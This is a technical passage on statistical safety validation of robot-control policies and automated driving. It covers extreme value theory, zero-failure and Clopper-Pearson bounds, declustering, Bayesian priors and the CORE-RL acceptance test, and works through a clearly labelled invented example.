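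The comparison was imprecise. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) reports that the curve could be fitted in two ways, which led to somewhat different conclusions. Using only a few of the most extreme events made the drivers look significantly safer than average. Åsljung's explanation, that they were trained test drivers, is plausible, but the crash statistics cannot confirm it because they describe ordinary drivers.

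The score can also change what counts as a failure. In simulations where another car cut in ahead, Åsljung found a quarter as many failures with a score calculated afterward from the actual motion as with one that predicted the motion by assuming constant acceleration. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) assessed ten ways of reducing road testing in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. They concluded that the accuracy of these collision estimates depends heavily on the score, and found no established criteria for choosing one. Their conclusion about accuracy draws on the studies by Åsljung and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm them. They still considered the method very promising, and Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues have since used it in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* to estimate the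 mean time between failures from Volvo field data.

Different types of crash often need different scores. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, reviewed 56 sources and found no score that is valid everywhere. Ordinary time-to-collision suits one car following another, while crossing paths require a two-dimensional version. Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues (2018), in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, scored drivers overtaking in a simulator by time-to-collision with the oncoming car and by the time gap to the car just passed. The drivers completed 1,287 passes and had nine head-on and two rear-end collisions. The researchers had to leave the collisions out of the fit because all were recorded as exactly zero, which a continuous distribution cannot fit. Impact speed would have distinguished a glancing contact from a fatal crash, but it is zero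 for every near miss. Åsljung leaves scores that reflect the severity of a failure to future work, so these driving studies provide evidence about how often collisions happen but not how severe they are.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested the approach at five road junctions in Leeds. They simulated five hours of traffic at each junction, took the smallest time-to-collision from each near miss, and compared the extrapolated crash rates with police records. With a standard rule-based traffic model, the time-to-collision values formed separate clusters, and the fits were invalid at four junctions and predicted no crashes at the fifth. A model trained on recorded human driving produced a smooth distribution. When the researchers fitted each simulated hour separately and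 averaged the predictions, the average fell within the 95% confidence interval for the actual crash rate at all five junctions.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the police recorded so few crashes that the intervals are wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have been within all five intervals. When the researchers pooled the five hours before fitting, only three predictions were within the intervals. At one junction with an actual rate of one crash a year, the prediction was 1.79 with separate fits and 0.01 with pooled data.

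The crashes in the learned model's simulations were a much worse guide. Scaling them up to a year gave either zero or far too many, including 47,304 crashes at a junction that had 2.67 a year. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of crashes in the training data, which meant the model could imitate near misses but not the behavior that causes crashes. Similarly, when a policy is tested in simulation, a severe violation caused by a simulator flaw is poor evidence about the real world, even if the score is well chosen.

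### What counts as one observation

Exact confidence limits require independent episodes. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws a new starting state and new random sensor and actuator disturbances for each episode. Episodes are not independent if anything carries over between them, such as a partly drained battery, an object the robot has moved, or the contents of the policy's memory.

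A rate measured with eight randomly placed hazards may not hold for 16 hazards or a narrow corridor. GS and colleagues calculate a separate limit for each level of disturbance, because a policy that is reliable with accurate sensors may fail with noisy ones. Situations that never occur in the test do not affect the measured rate.

Tetteh and Fleming use the same 100 random seeds for every policy's test episodes, which makes comparisons fairer because all the policies face the same starting layouts. However, the 300 episodes of three policies then cover only 100 starting layouts. A developer who keeps adjusting a policy until it does well on those seeds also needs new seeds for the final test.

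The policy should choose its actions during testing the same way it will when deployed. Always taking the mean action, as Tetteh and Fleming do, is appropriate if the deployed robot will do the same. If the deployed policy samples its actions at random, a test with mean actions misses any failures caused by an unlucky sample.

Episodes from several training seeds should not be pooled. If three policies fail in 0%, 0% and 3% of episodes, the pooled rate of 1% describes none of them. An operator deploying one policy needs that policy's rate. A researcher who wants to know how often an algorithm produces dangerous policies has only three observations, however many episodes each policy runs. Passes in the overtaking experiment are similarly grouped by driver, with 100 drivers making about 13 passes each. Cavadas and colleagues found that adding the driver's gender improved their model, which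 suggests that the passes did not all come from one distribution.

Episodes that end early also need a rule. Tetteh and Fleming add up the cost until the episode ends, so a hopping robot that falls at step 50 can have a cost of at most 50. A policy could keep its costs low by falling early. GS and colleagues prevent this by counting an episode as a failure if its cost exceeds the budget or it does not achieve its goal. Their rule is sensible for deciding whether to accept a policy, but the resulting failure rate mixes severe violations with harmless failures to finish. Giving every fall a cost of 1,000 would create an artificial cluster at the maximum cost. To estimate the rate of severe violations, it is better to record falls as a separate event with its own rate.

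### Policies that run without resets

Some policies, such as those controlling a warehouse robot or a heating system, run for weeks without a reset. The evaluator then has one long series of scores, in which high values tend to cluster. A robot that is deep inside a hazard zone at one step will probably still be there at the next. Counting each step as a separate violation would exaggerate the number of events and the amount of independent evidence. Taking one score per episode avoids this in episodic tests.

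Declustering groups neighboring exceedances into one event. A common rule ends an event once the score has stayed at or below the level for *r* consecutive steps, and keeps only the highest score from each event. If *r* is too small, one event becomes several, and if it is too large, unrelated events merge. A reasonable starting value for *r* is the number of steps the robot needs to leave a hazard and resume normal work. The evaluator can then check whether halving or doubling *r* changes the result. Liu and colleagues similarly keep one time-to-collision value for each near miss.

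The extremal index, θ, measures how strongly exceedances cluster. It lies between 0 and 1, and at high levels it is roughly one divided by the average number of exceedances per event. For independent scores it equals 1. If F(u) is the probability that a single step's score is at most *u*, then for a long run of *n* steps under stable conditions,

P(no score above u in n steps) ≈ F(u)^(nθ).

Suppose a robot exceeds the level on 600 of a million steps, and declustering groups these into 50 events. The estimate of θ is 50/600, or about 0.083. A shift of 10,000 steps contains six exceedances on average. If those steps were independent, the chance of a shift with no exceedance would be about 0.25%. With clustering it is about 61%, because the shift contains only half an event on average. The total time above the level is the same in both calculations, so if harm builds up with exposure, the evaluator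 should report the length of events as well as their rate.

Another option is to divide the record into equal blocks and keep the highest score from each. Åsljung points out that this discards useful data when several extreme events fall in one block, and that the blocks need to cover similar conditions if there are seasonal differences. For a warehouse with busy afternoons, each block should cover at least a whole day. Declustering does not remove slower changes, so if the robot's brakes wear out over several months, a rate estimated from early events will be too low for later months.

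## Return periods and what counting violations can prove

A severe violation that happens with probability p per episode has a return period of 1/p, the average number of episodes between one such violation and the next. If p is 0.001, the return period is 1,000 episodes, but the number of violations in each block of 1,000 varies. When episodes are independent, a block has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no severe violation, a 37% chance of containing exactly one, and a 26% chance of containing two or more. The chance of none is nearly the same for any long return period, because (1 − p)^(1/p) approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as p gets smaller. With p at 0.001, there is about a 50% chance that the first violation comes within 693 episodes, and a long run without one does not make a violation more likely in the next episode.

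Conversely, the return level for a period T is the level that a quantity should reach or exceed once every T time units, on average (Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025, *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*). If T is counted in episodes, this is the quantile q(1 − 1/T). For instance, if 5% of episodes have a cost above 100, the return level for 20 episodes is about 100.

Whether a return period is long enough depends on how many episodes the operator plans to run. Over n independent episodes, the expected number of severe violations is np, and

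P(at least one severe violation) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example from civil aviation, where a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime, even though the requirement sounds excessive for any one aircraft.

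### An invented test of 2,000 episodes

Suppose an evaluator runs a trained policy through 2,000 independent episodes of the robot task, under the same conditions as a planned deployment of 50,000 episodes. (All the figures are invented.) The mean cost is about 18, against a budget of 25. The cost exceeds 100 in 100 episodes, and the highest cost is 450. Before the test, the evaluator had set the threshold for a severe violation at 600, so the test contains none.

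The policy passes the usual test of the mean, but that test only weakly limits how often costs exceed 600. Even if the true mean were exactly 18, Markov's inequality would allow up to 3% of episodes, or 1,500 in the deployment, to have costs of 600 or more, whereas counting these episodes gives a much lower limit.

If each episode has probability p of a severe violation, a test of N episodes is clean with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls as p rises. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the zero-failure bound:

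p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For N = 2,000, the bound is 0.0015, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the return period is at least 668 episodes. This means that if the true rate were above 0.0015, a test with no violations would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 0.0015, which would require a prior distribution for p.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large N the bound is close to 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. At 90% confidence the numerator is 2.3, and at 99% it is 4.6.

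Even a rate of 0.0015 means about 75 severe violations over 50,000 episodes. The table shows what various true rates would mean for the test and the deployment.

| True return period | Chance that 2,000 test episodes are clean | Expected severe violations in 50,000 episodes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 668 | 5% | 75 | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 50 | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 5 | 99% |
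| 50,000 | 96% | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 0.05 | 5% |

A policy with a return period of 10,000 episodes would probably pass the test without a severe violation but would almost certainly have one in deployment. Passing the test is good evidence against a return period of 300 episodes, but it barely helps distinguish 10,000 from a million.

The bound is also the same for every level above the highest observed cost. The evaluator would get 0.0015 for a level of 500 or 900, although a cost above 900 is presumably rarer. The count also gives an upper bound on the return level. With 95% confidence, the level exceeded once in 668 episodes is at most 450. Counting gives no useful bound on the level exceeded once in 50,000 episodes, so the evaluator would have to extrapolate from a fitted tail.

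### Why a better bound needs an assumption

An upper limit of 0.0005 from the same clean test of 2,000 episodes would not be valid at 95% confidence. A policy with a true rate of 0.001 produces a clean test 14% of the time, and a method that gave this limit would be wrong each time. Its error rate for that policy would therefore be at least 14%, but 95% confidence allows at most 5%. The same argument rules out any limit below 0.0015, because a policy with a true rate just under 0.0015 has a slightly more than 5% chance of producing a clean test.

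Using the exact costs does not help by itself, for the same reason as in the earlier example of a robot that occasionally gets stuck. Suppose a second policy behaves like the first in 99.86% of episodes and gets stuck in the other 0.14%, at a cost of 700. It has a 6% chance of completing 2,000 episodes without getting stuck, in which case its record looks just like the first policy's. Even its true mean cost is only about 19, within budget.

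A method can therefore improve on counting only by ruling out some policies in advance or by collecting different data. Fitting a tail rules out the second policy by assumption, while targeted sampling can reduce the amount of testing needed by running dangerous situations more often. Either may be reasonable, but the gain is only as reliable as the evaluator's assumptions or knowledge about those situations.

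### When the test contains violations

If k of the N episodes are severe violations, the evaluator looks for the rate at which k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, the value of p that solves

Σ C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N − j) = 0.05, with j running from 0 to k,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of N. Software usually computes it as the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. With k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure bound.

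| Severe violations in 2,000 episodes | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Return period of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15% | 668 |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.24% | about 420 |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.31% | about 320 |
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.39% | about 260 |

The Clopper-Pearson bound holds for any sample size and any true rate, but it is usually slightly too high. The more familiar method, adding a couple of standard errors to the observed rate, fails when a test has no violations. The observed rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the upper limit is also zero. The choice of method matters much less for the 100 episodes with a cost above 100, where the observed rate is 5% and the Clopper-Pearson limit is 5.9%.

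### CORE-RL, an acceptance test for black-box policies

GS and colleagues built the CORE-RL procedure, published in October 2026, around this bound. It is meant for a buyer, such as a telecom operator, that can send observations to a vendor's policy and receive actions but cannot inspect the policy itself. The buyer counts failures and accepts the policy only if the upper limit on the failure rate is at most 5%.

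In these experiments, an episode fails if its cost exceeds a budget of 100 or it does not achieve its goal. Each of three Safety-Gymnasium tasks had four policies, two trained with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit of 25, and two trained with no safety constraint. Each policy ran for 10,000 episodes at each noise setting, with random errors added to the observations, the actions or both, at scales of 0, 5% and 10% of each variable's range. Further tests used bounded adversarial disturbances. Tests on a car-shaped robot also changed its mass and friction, delayed its actions by up to five steps and rearranged the course.

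A Bonferroni correction keeps the overall confidence at 90% across the nine noise settings by dividing the permitted 10% chance of error equally among them, so each bound has about 98.9% confidence.

Without noise, two of the 12 policies passed. Both came from TRPO-Lagrangian, whose three policies compare as follows.

| Task | Mean cost | Cost above 100 | Task not completed | Either failure | Upper limit | Result |
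|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged runner | 30 | 0% | 0.81% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| Point-shaped robot | 29 | 2.09% | 0.80% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |
| Car-shaped robot | 29 | 3.00% | 1.64% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |

The three policies have almost equal mean costs, but their costs exceeded 100 in 0, 209 and 300 out of 10,000 episodes. All three means are over the training limit of 25, so the ordinary test would have rejected these policies. It would not have shown that one almost never exceeds 100 while another does so about once in 33 episodes.

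We can't conclude much from the car's result because it is so close to the limit. With 5% noise added to its actions, the same policy failed in 4.44% of episodes, which was within the limit, so it passed. Noise is unlikely to have made the policy safer, and each rate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so chance is the more likely explanation. Sensor noise had a far larger effect, with 5% Gaussian noise in the observations raising the point-shaped robot's failure rate from 2.87% to 38.9%, mostly because the robot stopped reaching the goal.

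For the point-shaped robot, GS and colleagues also recalculated the limit at several budgets, averaged over the nine adversarial settings. It was 3.3% at a budget of 100, 1.19% at 500 and 1.07% at 1,000. No episode of this task can cost more than 1,000, so the last figure comes entirely from missed goals. The difference between the last two figures suggests that roughly one episode in 1,000 reached the goal at a cost above 500. Subtracting one limit from another gives only a crude estimate, but since the policy also had a high return, it is some evidence that capable policies can have rare high-cost episodes.

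### How many episodes to plan for

To show with 95% confidence that p is at most some target p*, the evaluator solves the zero-failure bound for N:

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p*).

For a target of one in 10,000, this takes 29,956 episodes without a severe violation, about 15 times as many as in the invented test. A policy that just met this target would still have about five severe violations in the deployment. If the operator wants at most a 5% chance of any severe violation in 50,000 episodes, the return period must be about 975,000 episodes. Demonstrating that takes 2.9 million episodes without one, or 58 times the length of the deployment.

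The plan also has to give a good policy a fair chance of passing. A policy with a return period of 100,000 episodes, ten times the requirement, would still fail 26% of the time because of at least one severe violation in 29,956 episodes. Allowing up to three violations raises the required number of episodes to about 77,500, but that policy then passes 99% of the time. A policy with only twice the required return period still passes less than half the time. Estimating the rate instead of bounding it takes even more episodes. An estimate within 20% of the true value needs about 96 violations, which means 960,000 episodes at a rate of one in 10,000.

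### The same problem in aviation and driving

Engineers faced this difficulty long before reinforcement learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A test of one unit would take over a million years, on average, to produce a failure, and a test of 10,000 units would take 114 years. They also examined models that extrapolate reliability gains as programmers fix bugs. For one program, the trend implied that finding the last bug that needed fixing would alone take 340,000 years.

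Their one exception is a system that receives inputs slowly and that engineers can test much faster than real time. They set it aside because flight control does not work that way, but it describes many policies that run in simulation. If an episode takes ten minutes on a real robot, 29,956 episodes take 208 days without a break. A simulator that runs 100 times faster needs about two days. Running enough episodes may therefore be feasible for moderate targets, and the greater uncertainty is whether the simulator produces severe violations as often as the real world does.

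*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do at least as well would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The paper concluded that test driving before release could not show whether self-driving cars match human drivers on deaths, though a few million miles could be enough for crashes and injuries, which are more common.

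Waymo, which operates driverless cars in several American cities, reports more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million. It covered those miles in operation, so they do not contradict the conclusion about testing before release. The 275 million figure also applies only to a record with no deaths and a system whose failure rate stays constant.

### Adding evidence from outside the test

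Designers usually know more about a robot than how many episodes it completed without a violation. They may have verified an emergency stop or operated similar policies. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with a test by expressing the evidence as a prior, a probability distribution for p before the test, and updating it with the test results.

With almost no prior knowledge, this makes little difference. Littlewood and Strigini show that after a failure-free period t₀, the chance of a further failure-free period t is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is 50% when the two periods are the same length. For the invented policy, the chance that all 50,000 deployment episodes are free of severe violations is 2,000/52,000, or 3.8%.

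Stronger priors help more, but evaluators can rarely justify a complete distribution for p, and after a clean test the answer depends heavily on that distribution's shape. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore require the assessor to state only a probability θ that the rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favorable conclusion.

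Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure, before testing, that p is at most one in 100,000, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at most one in 10,000. After a clean test, the least favorable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 100,000 and the other 10% just above one in 10,000. The odds in the policy's favor start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each clean episode multiplies them by about 1.00009, so about 8,300 clean episodes are enough, compared with 29,956 from counting alone. (The two kinds of 95% have different meanings, so this compares testing effort and not strength of proof.)

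Most of that confidence came from the prior. The 2,000 clean episodes in the invented test would raise it only from 90% to 91.5%. An evaluator who started at 50% would need about 32,700 clean episodes, more than counting requires, and one who started at 95% would need no test. Littlewood and Strigini made the same objection in 1993, arguing that an assessor who claims a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for 1,000 must essentially have believed the claim already.

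That belief is hard to justify from past projects. By their formula, someone who starts with no knowledge of a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row. In this example, a success is a policy with a return period of at least 100,000 episodes, and confirming one by counting takes about 300,000 episodes without a violation. Zhao and colleagues instead base the belief on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings a vehicle to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. This seems a more promising basis for a learned policy too, provided that the subsystem covers the violation in question.

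The failure record also needs to include the type of each failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) extended the method to a driving monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. They found that a log which counts failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

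### Stopping when the count looks good

The counting bounds above assume that the evaluator fixed the number of episodes in advance. An evaluator who checks the bound repeatedly and stops as soon as it passes has several chances to pass by luck.

GS and colleagues calculate that a policy meets their 5% limit at 90% confidence if it has no failures in 45 episodes, one failure in 77, two in 105 or three in 132. They suggest saving effort by extending a test only while the early results look promising. But a buyer who checks at each of these four points and accepts a policy the first time it passes will accept one with a true failure rate of exactly 5% about 20% of the time, when the maximum at 90% confidence should be 10%. Further checks would increase this error.

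Retesting after repairs has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests a policy for 29,956 episodes, finds a severe violation, adjusts the policy and starts again. If the adjustments do nothing and the true rate stays at one in 10,000 episodes, each new test has a 5% chance of finding no severe violations. The chance of at least one such clean test in 14 attempts is 51%. Readers of the final result need to know how many tests came before it.

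An evaluator can safely stop early to reject a policy. If the plan allows no severe violations, for example, the policy has already failed at the first one. To be able to accept early, the evaluator can divide the permitted error among a fixed number of checks. With four checks and 5% overall, each check gets 1.25%, and accepting the policy at the first check takes 43,819 clean episodes instead of 29,956.

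## Fitting the tail with peaks over threshold

The invented test of 2,000 episodes contained no cost above 600, but 100 episodes had a cost above 100. Suppose that 21 of them exceeded 200, six exceeded 300 and two exceeded 400. Each time the threshold rises by 100, between a fifth and a third of the episodes remain above it, and that fraction increases slowly. If a third remained at 500 and a third of those at 600, a test of this length would contain an average of 2 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22, episodes above 600, which is roughly one episode in 9,000.

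Peaks over threshold is a more careful version of this calculation. The evaluator picks a moderately high threshold u, fits a curve to the amounts by which costs exceed it, and extends the curve to the level of interest. The method assumes that moderately bad episodes are common enough to measure and that the curve still holds above the highest observed cost. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, trace the approach to the early 1970s. The name comes from the original practice of keeping only the highest value, or peak, in each cluster of high values, but it now covers any analysis of threshold excesses.

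### The two theorems behind the method

The choice of curve rests on a theorem about maxima. Let M be the highest cost in n independent episodes. As n grows, M creeps up toward the highest possible cost, so mathematicians subtract one constant from it and divide by another, both depending on n, to keep its distribution from collapsing onto a single value. The extreme value theorem states that if the rescaled maximum has any limiting distribution other than a single fixed value, that limit is a generalized extreme value distribution. For large n, therefore,

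P(M ≤ x) ≈ exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ)^(−1/ξ)),

with a location μ, a scale ψ and a shape ξ. The central limit theorem plays a similar role for averages. According to Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett first stated the result, and Boris Gnedenko later proved it rigorously.

The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem carries this over to excesses. If the maxima satisfy the condition above, then as u rises toward the highest possible cost,

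P(C − u > y, given C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) for y > 0,

and the largest error over all values of y shrinks to zero. The right-hand side is the survival function of the generalized Pareto distribution. Its scale σ depends on u (and is not a standard deviation, which the same letter stood for earlier). Its shape ξ is the same number as in the theorem about maxima.

Coles (2001) gives a short argument for the connection in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*. The maximum of n episodes stays at or below x only if every episode does, which has probability (1 − S(x))^n, or about exp(−nS(x)) when S(x) is small. Comparing this with the first formula shows that nS(x) is close to (1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ)^(−1/ξ). Dividing S(u + y) by S(u) then gives the second formula, with σ = ψ + ξ(u − μ).

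The condition is mild, and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, notes that all common continuous distributions satisfy it. Smith and Weissman give an exception whose tail falls only as 1/ln x, too slowly for any rescaling to work. They add that the theory typically fails for discrete distributions, such as the number of coin tosses before the first head, because the jumps between whole numbers stay large compared with the remaining tail.

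Strictly speaking, the episode cost C also fails the condition, because it takes whole-number values up to 1,000 and only one value lies above a threshold of 999. The generalized Pareto distribution can still be a good approximation at lower thresholds, but the theorem then only suggests a family of curves to fit and does not guarantee that the fit improves as u rises.

Even for a continuous score, nobody can verify the condition from data, as Bai, Lam and Engelke (2022) acknowledge in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Variance Reduction*. Coles concedes that extrapolation takes "a leap of faith", but argues that applications demand it and that these models have no serious competitor. This argument is a good reason to prefer the generalized Pareto distribution to other curves, but a weaker reason to extrapolate at all, since an evaluator can always report the counting bound.

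### What the shape parameter means

The distribution function of the excess y is

G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) if ξ ≠ 0, and G(y) = 1 − exp(−y/σ) if ξ = 0.

When ξ is negative, the formula applies only up to y = −σ/ξ, so the score has a maximum of u − σ/ξ. When ξ is zero, the tail decays exponentially, and when ξ is positive, it decays more slowly, as a power law. The table shows the difference for u = 100 and σ = 60.

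| ξ | Cost exceeded by 1 in 10 of the episodes above 100 | By 1 in 100 | By 1 in 1,000 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 223 | 321 | 399 | 700 |
| 0 | 238 | 376 | 514 | None |
| 0.1 | 255 | 451 | 697 | None |
| 0.3 | 299 | 696 | 1,489 | None |

At ξ = 0, every additional 138 units of cost make an episode ten times rarer. At ξ = 0.1, the first tenfold drop takes 155 units, the second 196 and the third 246. The four curves are hard to distinguish near the threshold, where most of the data are, but they diverge widely at the high costs whose frequency the evaluator needs to estimate.

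Another way to understand ξ is to ask how much worse an episode is likely to get once it is already bad. If excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, then excesses over any higher threshold v also follow one, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). Belzile and Davison call this property threshold stability. For ξ below 1, the mean excess over v is

(σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ).

With σ = 60 and ξ = 0.1, episodes that pass 100 exceed it by 67 on average, while those that pass 600 exceed it by 122. With ξ = 0, the average excess is 60 at both thresholds, and with a negative ξ it shrinks as the threshold approaches the maximum cost.

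### From episodes to a probability

Bai and colleagues apply the method to simulation runs in four steps, which need only small changes for a trained policy:

1. Run the frozen policy for N independent episodes and record each cost.
2. Choose a threshold u below the level *a* that defines a severe violation.
3. Subtract u from each of the k costs above it, and fit σ and ξ to the resulting excesses.
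4. Multiply the fitted probability that an excess is larger than *a* − u by the share of episodes above u, ζ = k/N.

The choice of u involves a compromise, since a low threshold brings in ordinary episodes that don't follow the tail and a high one leaves few excesses to fit. For the third step, the usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses y₁, …, y_k most probable. In practice, software maximizes the logarithm of the likelihood,

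−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

If ξ is fixed at zero, the best σ is the average excess. Otherwise there is no closed formula, and the software has to search for the best values. It must reject any pair of values that puts the maximum below an observed cost. For instance, σ = 60 and ξ = −0.2 would give a maximum of 400, which the episode with a cost of 450 rules out.

Belzile and Davison note that the usual large-sample theory for the estimates requires the shape parameter ξ to be above −1/2. For ξ below −1, the likelihood can grow without limit as the fitted maximum cost approaches the highest observed cost, so the software has to use a local maximum of the likelihood instead.

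The fourth step gives the tail-probability formula:

P(C > a) = ζ(1 + ξ(a − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

As ξ approaches zero, this becomes P(C > a) = ζ exp(−(a − u)/σ). If ξ is negative and *a* is at or beyond the fitted maximum, the estimate is zero.

Setting the probability to 1/m and solving for the cost gives the return level for m episodes:

x_m = u + (σ/ξ)((mζ)^ξ − 1), or u + σ ln(mζ) when ξ = 0.

The return-level formula applies only when mζ is greater than 1, because otherwise the answer would lie below the threshold.

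### The fitted running example

In the invented test, the threshold is u = 100 and the share of episodes above it is ζ = 100/2,000 = 0.05. Suppose that the fit gives σ = 60 and ξ = 0.1. Then

P(C > 600) = 0.05 × (1 + 0.1 × 500/60)^(−10) = 0.05 × 1.833^(−10) ≈ 0.00012.

That is about 1.2 episodes in 10,000, or a return period of roughly 8,600 episodes. The return level for 10,000 episodes is

100 + 600 × (500^0.1 − 1) ≈ 617.

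Over the planned deployment of 50,000 episodes, the estimate implies about 5.8 severe violations and a 99.7% chance of at least one. It also implies that an episode's cost would exceed 812 once in 50,000 episodes on average. Counting alone gave an upper bound of 75 severe violations and no useful bound on the once-in-50,000-episodes cost.

The estimate of 5.8 is a best guess that can be too low, and it assumes that the robot never gets stuck in the way described earlier. The 75 is a 95% upper confidence limit and does not require that assumption.

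A quick check is to compare the curve with the test results. The fitted return level for 2,000 episodes is 451, and the highest cost in the 2,000 test episodes was 450. A large mismatch would have been a reason to reject the fit, but this agreement is weak evidence about costs of 600, which are outside the observed range.

The estimates become much less reliable as the curve is extended further beyond the data. Bai and colleagues tested the method on normally distributed values, whose true probabilities are known. They generated a million values, fitted the top thousand, and repeated this 1,000 times. For an event with a probability of 1.05 in a million, which would occur about once in each data set, the estimates averaged 1.01 in a million, with a standard deviation of 0.61 in a million. For an event with a probability of 1.27 in 10 billion, the average estimate was more than four times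 too high, while half of the estimates were less than 2% of the true value.

The running example is closer to the first case, because a return period of 8,600 episodes is only about four times the test length. But its fit uses 100 excesses, a tenth as many as theirs.

### How much depends on the shape

The next table changes ξ and leaves everything else as it was.

| ξ | Chance of a cost above 600, with σ = 60 | Expected severe violations in 50,000 episodes | Return level for 50,000 episodes | Chance of a cost above 600, with σ adjusted |
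|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 0.00004 | 426 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 0 | 1 in 83,000 | 0.6 | 569 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 8,600 | 5.8 | 812 | 1 in 8,600 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 1,300 | 38 | 1,991 | 1 in 2,400 |

With σ fixed, moving ξ from −0.1 to 0.3 raises the estimated chance of a severe violation by a factor of almost a million. This exaggerates the effect of ξ, because a real fit would change σ as well. The data largely determine the average excess, σ/(1 − ξ), so a higher ξ usually comes with a lower σ. The last column uses σ values of 73.3, 66.7, 60 and 46.7 in turn, which keep the average excess at 66.7, its value in the original fit. The estimates then differ by a factor of nearly 800.

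A factor of 800 is still enough to change the decision. The operator would expect about 20 severe violations during the deployment at the top of the range, and would almost certainly see none at the bottom. These values of ξ are plausible, since its standard error is about 0.11 with 100 excesses.

With smaller data sets, even the sign of ξ may be uncertain. *Statistical Extreme Value Theory (EVT) Part II* (Gilleland, 2014) fitted the damage from hurricanes that cost more than $6 billion and estimated ξ at 0.51, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 1.18. Damage could therefore have a fixed maximum or a tail so heavy that the mean is infinite.

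### Scores with a ceiling

The return level of 1,991 in the table is impossible, because an episode's cost in this task cannot exceed 1,000. Even at ξ = 0.1, the curve gives each episode a probability of about 1 in 190,000 of exceeding that limit, or a 23% chance of at least one such episode during the deployment.

If a score has a maximum and satisfies the theorem, its shape ξ must be negative or zero in the limit. Smith and Weissman state this as part of Gnedenko's condition, under which ξ can be positive only if the score has no upper limit. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, show that a heavy tail cut off at a fixed maximum has ξ = −1, the same as a uniform distribution, because the density is almost flat just below the cutoff.

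The fitted value of 0.1 therefore describes only the range the test covered, from 100 to 450. To see how the shape can change farther out, divide the survival function at x by the density at x. For a generalized Pareto distribution, this ratio is a straight line with slope ξ, so for other distributions its slope can serve as a local shape. If the running example's curve is cut off at 1,000 and rescaled, the slope at cost x is

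0.1 − 1.1 × ((x + 500)/1,500)^10.

The slope is 0.09 at a cost of 450 and 0.05 at 600. It then falls to −0.16 at 800, −0.45 at 900 and −1 at the ceiling. No analysis of costs up to 450 could reveal this drop, but the evaluator knows about the ceiling from the rules of the task.

For a level of 600, the error is small. Removing the impossible costs above 1,000 and rescaling the rest changes the estimated return period from 8,600 to about 9,000 episodes. If the ceiling instead arises because the episode ends while the robot is still in a hazard zone, the estimate doesn't change, since those episodes still have costs above 600. The error grows with the level and the shape parameter ξ. At a level of 950, about 71% of the estimated probability belongs to costs above 1,000. With ξ = 0.3 and σ = 60, that share is more than a fifth even at a level of 600.

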